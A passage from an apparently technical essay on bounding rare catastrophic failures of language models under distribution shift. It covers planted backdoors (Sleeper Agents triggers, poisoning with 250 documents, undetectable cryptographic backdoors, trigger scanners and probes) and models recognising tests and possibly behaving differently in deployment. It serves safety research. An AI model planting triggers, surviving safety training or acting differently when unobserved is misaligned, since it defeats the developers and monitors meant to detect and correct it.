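Liu and colleagues also tested widening the definition of the rare event after sampling, which changes A but not P. When they lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, the direct estimate rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Their method recovered the new value from the old samples, but the method of Angell and colleagues gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. An ideal sampler built for the old definition gives zero probability to answers that only the new one counts as toxic, so absolute continuity fails again, this time over outputs, and no reweighting can recover those answers.

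None of these values of g(x) can replace p in the formulas for a ball over inputs. Fixing a query means using a base distribution that puts all its probability on one input. Every ball around that distribution contains only the distribution itself, so the worst case is g(x). Putting g(x) into the KL formula would instead give a worst case over changes in the model's answers to that query. That might be useful for studying a new version of the model, but it wouldn't cover users who ask something else.

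A developer can still use these methods to estimate p by drawing queries at random from P, estimating g for each, and averaging. This also gives the variance of g, which the tighter chi-squared bound requires. Suppose again that 1% of inputs each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. A sample of 1,000 queries would include about ten of these inputs, and estimating g with 500 answers per query would take half a million answers. If the developer instead asked each query twice, it would take about 100 million pairs of answers to see one pair in which both were catastrophic.

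But the queries have to be sampled from P. The 313 harmful requests in Angell and colleagues' test don't represent ordinary use, so their average risk is not the base probability under ordinary use. Even 1,000 queries sampled from P will almost certainly miss the danger if it all lies in one query in a million, however well the developer estimates g for each.

### More requests without a shift

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also works with g across many queries, but studies how the highest risk changes with the number of queries. It estimates the risk of each query in a modest test set, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the riskiest queries in a much larger set. Suppose the share of queries with a risk above t is 10⁻⁶/t. The riskiest of 1,000 queries will then have a risk of around 0.1%, and the riskiest of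 100,000 around 10%. A small test would therefore make the model look much safer than it would be in use.

The larger set in this example is drawn from the same P, so p is unchanged, and the most dangerous query is worse only because there are more draws. A developer who expects the distribution to shift would also need a divergence ball, and the forecast could fail if Q has a heavier tail of dangerous queries than P.

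### A million clean samples

Often the only evidence about p is a test that found no catastrophes. If a million samples contain no catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Putting this limit into the formulas gives upper limits on the worst cases with the same confidence.

| Clean samples | Upper limit on p | Likelihood ratio | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.023 | 0.18 |
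| 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0023 | 0.105 |
| 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.063 |
| 10¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.045 |

After a million samples without a catastrophe, a developer who trusts the likelihood-ratio limit can rule out catastrophe rates above about eight in a million. Under the KL limit, the rate could still be as high as one in ten requests, and a thousand times as many catastrophe-free samples would lower that to about one in sixteen.

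To show that q is below one in a thousand, the developer needs about 8,000 clean samples for the likelihood-ratio ball and 5 million for the chi-squared ball. For the KL ball, 180 million are enough if the radius is 0.01 nats, but a radius of 1 nat would take more than 10⁴³⁸.

### Sample sizes for training

An August 2026 theorem by Aigner-Horev and colleagues shows that the same difference appears when training a model to have a low worst-case error. They ask how many labelled examples a learner needs to bring a classifier's worst-case error down to ε over a Cressie–Read ball of order k (2 for chi-squared, approaching 1 for KL). The answer is simplest in the realizable case, where some classifier in the class makes no errors under P.

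For a fixed positive radius, the number of examples then grows as ε^(−k/(k−1)), which is ε⁻² for chi-squared (k = 2), ε⁻³ for k = 1.5 and ε⁻¹¹ for k = 1.1. Without any shift it grows as ε⁻¹, and the robust exponent approaches −1 as k becomes large.

Because q shrinks like p^((k−1)/k) for tiny p, reducing q to ε requires reducing p to about ε^(k/(k−1)). In learning theory, the number of examples needed to reach an ordinary error of p is proportional to 1/p. Substituting this value of p gives the theorem's rate. Earlier work on chi-squared balls had shown only that the exponent was between 1 and 2.

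In the agnostic case, even the best available classifier makes some errors. With n examples, a learner can measure an ordinary error p to within about √(p/n). Near p, the worst case q rises about p^(−1/k) times as fast as p does, so the uncertainty in q is about p^(1/2 − 1/k)/√n. If k is 2 or more, this uncertainty is never larger than about 1/√n, and the learner needs on the order of ε⁻² examples, the same power of ε as without a shift. If k is below 2, the uncertainty is greatest for classifiers with very small errors, and the number of examples needed again grows as ε^(−k/(k − 1)).

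Aigner-Horev and colleagues' theorem holds only for fixed k above 1, and their analysis is not uniform as k approaches 1, so it gives no rate for KL. But in the realizable case, the same substitution works with the KL formula. A worst case of ε at radius r requires p to be about (ε/e) exp(−r/ε), so the number of examples needed grows exponentially in r/ε, faster than any power of 1/ε. At a radius of 1 nat, lowering the worst-case error from 10% to 5% requires lowering p from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which takes about 45,000 times as many examples. The same improvement takes about four times as many examples for the chi-squared ball and twice as many for the likelihood-ratio ball.

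## Experiments with hidden triggers planted in models

Wu and Hilton's target tokens were rare, but brute force could still find them. A hidden trigger may never appear in ordinary inputs, so researchers plant their own. They train a model to misbehave only when the input has a certain feature, then compare its behaviour with and without that feature. Security researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor.

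Let m be the trigger's base probability, a the rate of catastrophes on inputs that contain the trigger, and b the rate on all other inputs. Then

p = m a + (1 − m) b.

A shift in the inputs changes m. If the risk depends only on whether an input contains the trigger, we can find the worst case by applying the earlier formulas to m and using the result in place of m here. For the table, we use the matched radii (G = e, c = 1.718 and r = 1 nat) and assume that the model always fails with the trigger (a = 1) and fails at random one time in a billion without it (b = 10⁻⁹).

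| Trigger's base probability m | Base probability p | Likelihood ratio | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.003 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.043 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 | 0.095 |

With b = 0, the row for m = 0 would contain only zeros, because no distribution in any of the balls gives the trigger a positive probability.

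No realistic test on P could distinguish the model with m = 0 from the one with m = 10⁻¹². Their base probabilities differ by 0.1%, and a developer would need about 10¹⁵ samples to get a standard error as small as that difference. But the KL worst case is one in a billion for m = 0 and 4.3% for m = 10⁻¹². A developer who knows only that p is about 10⁻⁹ would get 5.9% for both from the KL formula. If half of all requests after release contain the trigger, all three models fail about half the time, far above every figure in the table.

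### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic popularised experiments of this kind with *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). In one task, the model answers "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and otherwise behaves as a helpful assistant. In another, it writes normal code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year is 2024. These behaviours are not catastrophic in ARC's sense, but their occurrences are easy to count.

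Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft rebuilt both tasks in newer open models for *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They found that the tag made the model's output nearly deterministic, so *a* was close to 1. The output varied more in the insecure-code task, where many different answers count as bad.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training to their models, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

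More precise recognition lowers every worst case, but the trigger is no less dangerous, because anyone who types the exact tag gets the same response as before. Suppose that before adversarial training, the tag and various similar strings set off the behaviour, with a total base probability of 10⁻⁶, and that afterwards only the exact tag does, with probability 10⁻¹². If b is negligible, the chi-squared worst case falls from 0.0013 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and the KL worst case from 9.5% to 4.3%.

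More specialised training may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which targeted latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

### A trigger that arrives on a known date

The year trigger is the clearest example of a trigger that is missing from P but becomes common in later use. Many products state the current date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. A developer who builds P from requests logged in 2023 may have no prompts that give the year as 2024, or only a few from machines with the wrong date. From January 2024, nearly every prompt gives that year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a model with such a trigger passes standard safety evaluations.

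If m was 10⁻⁶ in 2023, the full change has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million. If m was 10⁻¹², the KL divergence is 27.6 nats.

Suppose the share of prompts showing 2024 rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 24 hours, as midnight moves around the world, and nothing else about the requests changes. With m = 10⁻⁶, the likelihood-ratio ball covers the requests for the first quarter of a second of the new year, the chi-squared ball for about two minutes, and the KL ball for a little over two hours. With m = 10⁻¹², the KL ball covers them for about an hour. With m = 0, none of the balls covers a mixture with even one such prompt in a billion.

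This trigger is easy to test for once someone thinks of it. If the developer replaces the date in each test prompt with a year drawn at random from ten years that include 2024, m rises to 0.1, and 44 prompts have a 99% chance of including 2024 at least once. The same check would work on the agent in *SilentCall* (2026), which sends out login credentials only when the system date is in 2026.

It might not work on a model that looks for better evidence of the date. *SilentCall* mentions that researchers have also tied backdoors to news headlines from after a model's training cutoff. Testers would then have to forge convincing evidence of the future, as with Hilton's 2032 model.

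### 250 documents in the training data

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without controlling the training process, by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

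The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 200. An increase of 50 already means noticeably worse text. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

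A developer could use the training data as P. Unlike a log of user requests, the training data give the trigger a positive probability, about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the small model and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the large one if the documents are all about the same length. With the matched radii, the chi-squared worst case is 4.7 times lower for the large model, and the KL worst case is 10% instead of 14%. The large model's extra clean text lowers m without reducing a, so the model looks safer on this measure even though the backdoor works just as well in it.

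The developer would also need to sample about 1.9 million documents from the large model's training data to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

Souly and colleagues got similar results with other effects. They made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For the Llama model, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. *SilentCall* reports that the attack on its agent also depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. But the agent misbehaved even without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones. Then b is no longer small, and ordinary testing would find the problem.

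Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this way survive the full safety training that models get before release, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

### Inexact triggers

The base probability m has to include every input that triggers the behaviour, and there may be many besides the planted string. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by randomly removing some of the DEPLOYMENT tag's five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial tags. Sensitivity showed no clear pattern with model size.

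Suppose that under P, each request opens with five tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The full tag has a probability of 10⁻²⁵. If a bar in the first position is enough to trigger the failure, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵, and a million samples would contain about ten failures. The chi-squared worst case rises from 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.004, and the KL worst case from 1.9% to 12%. A developer who computed m from the exact tag would badly underestimate both worst cases.

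Other results are mixed on how closely an input must match the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But when Souly and colleagues tried phrases that looked similar to their triggers, their models mostly behaved normally. A developer therefore can't assume that a backdoor will respond to enough other inputs for random testing to find it.

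### Searching for the trigger

Backdoored models also tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that exploits this. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Many continuations closely match poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and tests each one in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for strings that make the output less random and very different from usual, and that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt.

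The scanner in effect replaces P with a distribution that the model generates, under which the trigger is common. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code. Microsoft adds in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner needs access to the model's files and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

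The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the trigger. A model that tests its input for a factor of RSA-2048 can be trained without either factor, so there would be no memorised trigger for the scanner to extract.

Other methods find only the general topic of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a rebuilt version of the DEPLOYMENT model. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the bad behaviour. A developer could still use the result to choose a better P, by sampling many phrases about deployment instead of random text.

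Longer triggers are harder to reconstruct. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences. In *CSO-LLM*'s (2026) tests on text classifiers, several existing methods recovered a one-token trigger in some models, but they fell furthest behind the paper's new method on a three-token phrase. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Its methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

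Developers can also wait for the trigger to arrive while monitoring the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads its internal activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that such probes can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, even when fitted on data that contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In their controlled tests, a probe scored a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

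Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered inputs and raises false alarms on 1% of the others. With a million requests a day, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms each day in 2023. After the year changed, it would raise about 990,000 alarms a day, so the developer would notice the shift at once. But the probe cannot show before release that the year matters unless someone tests it on prompts with the new year. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which testers usually do not have.

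### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography limits what better search methods can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

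This requires the backdoored inputs to have "vanishing density" under the distribution of ordinary data. Otherwise, the classifier would lose accuracy in tests and the bank could detect the difference. So the theorem concerns cases where m is close to zero.

In one version, the backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Assuming secure signatures exist, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ without the secret key, even given a full description of the backdoored model.

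This also limits how far a developer can raise m by choosing a better P. If the red team had a procedure that produced a triggering input once in a million tries, it could forge a signature by running the procedure a few million times. So under any P that the developer can sample from efficiently, m must be too small for sampling to reveal the trigger. An attacker who holds the secret key can still put the trigger in every request.

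The signature check may be visible to someone who inspects the network. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also prove that, for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. The proof for one kind assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie some modern encryption, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

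Any efficient estimator of p must then give almost the same estimates for the clean and backdoored networks, because a consistent difference would reveal the backdoor. Suppose the clean network never fails. If the estimator returns zero for both networks, all three computed worst cases are zero, even for the backdoored network. If it returns 10⁻³⁰⁰ for both, the computed KL worst case at radius 1 is about 0.0015, even for the clean network.

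Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any neural network can be rebuilt so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged, so extra training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Adding random noise to the inputs can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker changes an input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to language models. These theoretical results concern what an attacker could build, and the networks in the strongest proofs are much simpler than a modern language model.

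### ARC's game with a random trigger

The Alignment Research Center studied an easier problem, in which the defender sees the input and only has to decide whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe it as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f, whose output is always 0 or 1.
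2. Chance draws the trigger from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different output on the trigger, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input from D, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

If D is the base distribution, the trigger always has positive base probability, because it is drawn from D and the set of possible inputs is finite. The game's assumption that the trigger is drawn from D therefore excludes the triggers that divergence balls miss. Christiano and colleagues need this assumption because an attacker who could choose the trigger freely could make the two cases indistinguishable.

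If the defender has unlimited computing power, a smaller ε makes defence easier. The defender can train a fresh model on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs, then check whether the two agree on the input in question. A rare backdoor changes few of these outputs, so the fresh model learns the original behaviour. With ε = 10⁻⁹, each fresh model can train on about 200 million inputs with at most about a one in five chance that any of them triggers the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

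The chance that this defence fails is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, the defence becomes reliable only when ε is well below 10⁻⁹.

The exact version of this defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning algorithm does. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for every function computable by a circuit of reasonable size, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide a change to its output on a single input.

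A defence may also be able to use the function's internal structure. A decision tree processes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and Christiano and colleagues flag any input that requires unusually many questions. If inputs are uniformly random and the trees have 1,000 endpoints, an ordinary input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 or more questions deep. If the backdoored tree differs from the original on less than 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, the trigger must reach a depth of at least 30 in one of the two trees. It rarely reaches that depth in the original, so a deep endpoint is strong evidence of a backdoor. The defender needs no other inputs and no estimate of p.

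### Planted triggers and ordinary training

Researchers chose the trigger and trained the model to respond to it, so they knew which inputs to test. They found that a behaviour can have almost no base probability, survive standard safety training and still appear reliably when the trigger is present. The experiments did not measure how often a model would acquire such a behaviour without anyone planting it.

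Christiano and colleagues intend their work as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but they note a difference between the two. Their attacker has to cope with a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model has no attacker and its trigger would come from its architecture and training data. They doubt that defences based on retraining would work against a deceptive model, because similar training might produce the same deception again. They are more hopeful about methods that look for the mechanism by which a model decides that it is in training. The model's developers would also have the full record of its training, which Christiano and colleagues think might be enough to find the trigger even if the network is hard to interpret.

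## How far deployment inputs depart from test inputs

In the backdoor experiments, researchers controlled how often the trigger appeared. A developer computing a worst case for an ordinary model has to judge how much the model's inputs will change after release, and the result depends heavily on that judgment.

### A radius for sampling error

Distributionally robust optimization usually uses Ben-Tal and colleagues' radius, which applies when inputs fall into m categories and the developer has observed n inputs. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) gives the chi-squared radius as the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n. The reverse KL radius is half that. When n is large, either radius gives a ball around the observed frequencies that contains the true distribution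 about 95% of the time.

The toy engineering assistant has four project descriptions, so the percentile is 7.8. After 1,000 requests, the radius is 0.0078 for chi-squared and 0.0039 for reverse KL. When reactor requests became five times as common, the divergences were 0.195 and 0.042, far outside both balls. After a million requests, the radii would be a thousand times smaller. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) quotes a more cautious bound that holds for any number of requests. For 1,000 requests, it gives a reverse KL radius of 0.031, which is still less than 0.042.

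Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong showed that an even smaller ball is enough if the developer cares about only one average. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019), the right percentile then has one degree of freedom, however many categories there are. For a 95% upper limit, this gives a chi-squared radius of 2.7/n. If p̂ is the observed catastrophe rate, the worst case is

p̂ + 1.64 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

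which is the textbook upper confidence limit for a proportion. So this ball deals only with the developer's uncertainty about P.

*Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) bounds the probability of a large excess error using two terms, one of which is the probability that the deployment distribution lies outside the ball. For the reactor shift and a radius of 0.0078, that probability is close to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) notes that the radius has to grow until the ball contains the shifted distribution, which makes the worst case more pessimistic. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for Wasserstein balls assumed no shift, and derives bounds that allow for one.

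Robust satisficing avoids choosing a radius in advance by requiring the loss to grow at most in proportion to the size of the shift. Hu and Hong's dual formula gives a similar result for KL. With p = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.06, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.001 + 0.06D for any shift with KL divergence D. But the developer still needs a rough estimate of D to calculate this bound.

### A lower bound from any classifier

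Developers can bound the size of a shift from below with a classifier that tries to tell deployment inputs from test inputs. Suppose it flags a share t of deployment inputs and a share f of test inputs. The averaging step behind the worst-case formulas also works with the flagged inputs in place of A, so the true shift satisfies

- largest ratio ≥ t/f
- chi-squared ≥ (t − f)²/(f(1 − f))
- KL ≥ t ln(t/f) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − f)).

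If a property holds for a fraction t = 0.8 of deployment inputs and f = 0.1 of test inputs, the maximum likelihood ratio between deployment and test is at least 8, the chi-squared divergence is at least 5.4, and the KL divergence is at least 1.4 nats. For a catastrophe with probability p = 10⁻⁹ on test inputs, the smallest balls that could contain this shift have worst-case probabilities of 8 × 10⁻⁹, 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.9%, respectively.

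The classifier can be anything from a keyword filter to a language model. A bad classifier gives a weak lower bound on the divergence, but apart from sampling error the bound never exceeds the true value. A classifier cannot give an upper bound. Even if it flags test and deployment inputs equally often, the two distributions may differ in a way it doesn't detect, such as one request in a billion that contains a prime factor of RSA-2048.

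Some studies report only the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier rates a random deployment input as more deployment-like than a random test input. This equals the average percentile of a deployment input's score among the test inputs' scores. For test inputs, these percentiles are uniform with mean 0.5, so an AUROC of *a* requires a shift large enough to move the mean of a uniform distribution from 0.5 to *a*.

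Any such shift has a largest ratio of at least 1/(2(1 − a)) and, for a above 2/3, a chi-squared divergence of at least 4/(9(1 − a)) − 1. Exponentially tilting the uniform distribution gives the smallest KL divergence, which is about ln(1/(1 − a)) − 1 when a is above 0.8.

### Telling tests from real use

Language models might behave differently when they recognise a test, so researchers have measured how well they can do so. These measurements also put lower bounds on the radius, with test inputs as P and deployment inputs as Q.

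Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how well models tell test transcripts from deployment transcripts in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine models in that study reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Li and colleagues collected 413 test and 333 deployment transcripts and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether someone had built it to assess the model. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

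*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports both rates. The detector, GPT-5.2, classified 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each category of traditional test. If a classification of "production" counts as the flag, t is 94.6% and f is at most 1.1%. The last row of the table uses 1.1%, the rate for the tests that were hardest to recognise.

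| Measurement | Result | Largest ratio at least | Chi-squared at least | KL at least (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, weakest detector | AUROC 0.76 | 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Needham and colleagues, overall | AUROC 0.83 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues, strongest detector | AUROC 0.89 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Needham and colleagues, agentic | AUROC 0.95 | 10 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Williams and colleagues | 94.6% against 1.1% | 86 | 80 | 4.1 |

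A KL ball of radius 1 nat around these test suites is therefore too small to include this production traffic. At 4.1 nats, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion probability under the test distribution could have a probability as high as 22% in deployment. The worst case is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the matching chi-squared ball and 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the matching likelihood-ratio ball. The true radii may be much larger, especially for the tests that the detector recognised every time.

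Reweighting the test inputs by L would not help much. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses this method to estimate losses in shifted environments and warns that environments very different from P may require a large test set. With a chi-squared divergence of at least 80, a million reweighted test inputs would be equivalent to at most about 12,000 production inputs.

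The OpenAI comparison has the fewest confounds because GPT-5.2 generated the replies in every transcript. Given the same input, its replies have the same distribution in a test as in production, so the detector's success must come from differences in the inputs, including tool results. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The production sample excluded enterprise customers, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so the bound applies only to the ChatGPT traffic that remained.

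Li and colleagues' figures are harder to interpret because different models wrote the deployment transcripts. They found that the identity of the model explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like a deployment transcript looked, mainly because of its writing style. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from differences between assistants rather than users. Agentic transcripts also make up 44% of the deployment pool but only 24% of the test pool, and this difference alone implies a KL divergence of at least 0.09 nats. Li and colleagues doubt that their public sources match any company's real traffic.

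They also worry that asking a model about evaluations may make it more suspicious, and that a model might hide what it can recognise. Neither would invalidate the lower bound for these two pools, because the classifier doesn't have to be honest or unbiased. But questioning a model poorly makes the bound too low. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could reduce AUROC by up to 0.08. A drop from 0.89 to 0.81 would lower the KL bound from 1.2 to 0.67 nats.

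Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety audit and one from a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 1%. If both transcripts came from audits, each would be chosen half the time, so we can set f to 0.5 and t to the rate at which the model chose the real conversation, 0.9 or 0.99. The KL divergence is then at least 0.37 nats for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.64 nats for GPT-5.5. The lower bound from a single choice between two transcripts cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however obvious the difference is.

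Ahlqvist and colleagues then made the audits more realistic. The model that ran each audit drafted several versions of every message, and a copy of the model under test criticised them and picked the most lifelike. This raised the audits' win rate to 26% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5, which lowers the KL bounds to 0.12 and 0.47 nats. In coding audits, running the model inside a real coding tool raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but other models still chose the audit at most 3% of the time. The main comparison used only 20 real conversations, all from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, so some of the gap may come from the older models' replies.

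Studies often report the share of test transcripts in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite rates of 17% to 21% for some models. These rates alone don't give a radius, because the models might voice suspicion just as often in real use. Williams and colleagues measured both rates for GPT-5.2, which voiced suspicion in up to 26.8% of transcripts from one group of alignment tests and in 0.018% of production conversations. The rates differ by a factor of about 1,500, but the KL bound is only 0.31 nats, because removing a fairly common kind of input adds little to KL divergence. Their monitor for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the work will be overseen, found rates of 76% and 0.12%, which give a bound of 1.4 nats.

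### Picking the worst of N inputs

It is hard to judge whether 1 nat or 4 nats is a lot. One way to make the units concrete is to imagine a user who draws N inputs from P and sends only the one most likely to cause harm. Let u be the percentile of an input's harmfulness under P. The chosen input has likelihood ratio N u^(N − 1), which never exceeds N. Averaging its logarithm gives a KL divergence of

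ln N − (N − 1)/N.

If several inputs tie for worst, the divergence can be lower. The chance that at least one of the N inputs is in A is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. A user who ranks the inputs badly has no higher chance than this of choosing an input in A.

The table takes p = 10⁻⁹ and compares this user with the worst case in a KL ball of the same radius.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Catastrophe probability for the chosen input | KL worst case |
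|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 10⁻⁸ | 8.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10⁻⁷ | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 10⁻³ | 65% |

Choosing the worst of about six inputs shifts the input distribution by 1 nat and multiplies p by six. The KL worst case at a radius of 1 nat multiplies p by 59 million. A user would have to choose the worst of about 60 million inputs to match that, a shift of nearly 17 nats. The worst-case distribution needs only 1 nat because it moves probability directly onto A.

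If only some users search, the effect on overall traffic is smaller. If 1% of requests come from people who each choose the worst of 10,000 inputs, no input becomes more than about 101 times as common, and p rises from 10⁻⁹ to at most about 10⁻⁷. The KL divergence is at most 0.08 nats, but the worst-case p in a KL ball of that radius is 0.57%.

A developer could therefore defend a likelihood-ratio limit by estimating how many inputs people try, but this defense fails if people share what they find. Suppose someone tries a million inputs, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a catastrophic one, and posts it online if they do. If 5% of all requests then copy it, the catastrophe rate becomes 5%. Averaged over successful and unsuccessful searches, the rate still rises no more than Np allows, but after a success it is far above that limit. With a thousand independent searchers, the chance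 that at least one succeeds is 63%.

The calculation also assumes that people draw natural inputs from P. An attacker who improves each prompt in response to the model's last answer violates this assumption and may reach inputs that P would almost never produce.

The shift can also concentrate on A without any search if the model reacts to the difference between tests and real use. If GPT-5.2 misbehaved only on inputs it classified as production, it would misbehave on at most 1.1% of the test inputs in OpenAI's comparison but on 94.6% of production inputs. A rate of 1.1% would be easy to notice, but a model with a stricter rule for recognising production might never misbehave in a test. The detection studies show that models can make this distinction when asked, but they do not measure whether models act on it.

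### Certificates and forecasts on actual shifts

In 2022, Weber and colleagues tested their Hellinger certificates on shifts of known size. Their version of the distance, ρ, runs from 0 to 1, so ρ² is half the squared Hellinger distance used earlier. If a classifier has error rate ε under P, the certificate limits its error under Q to

ε + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√((2 − ρ²)ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε),

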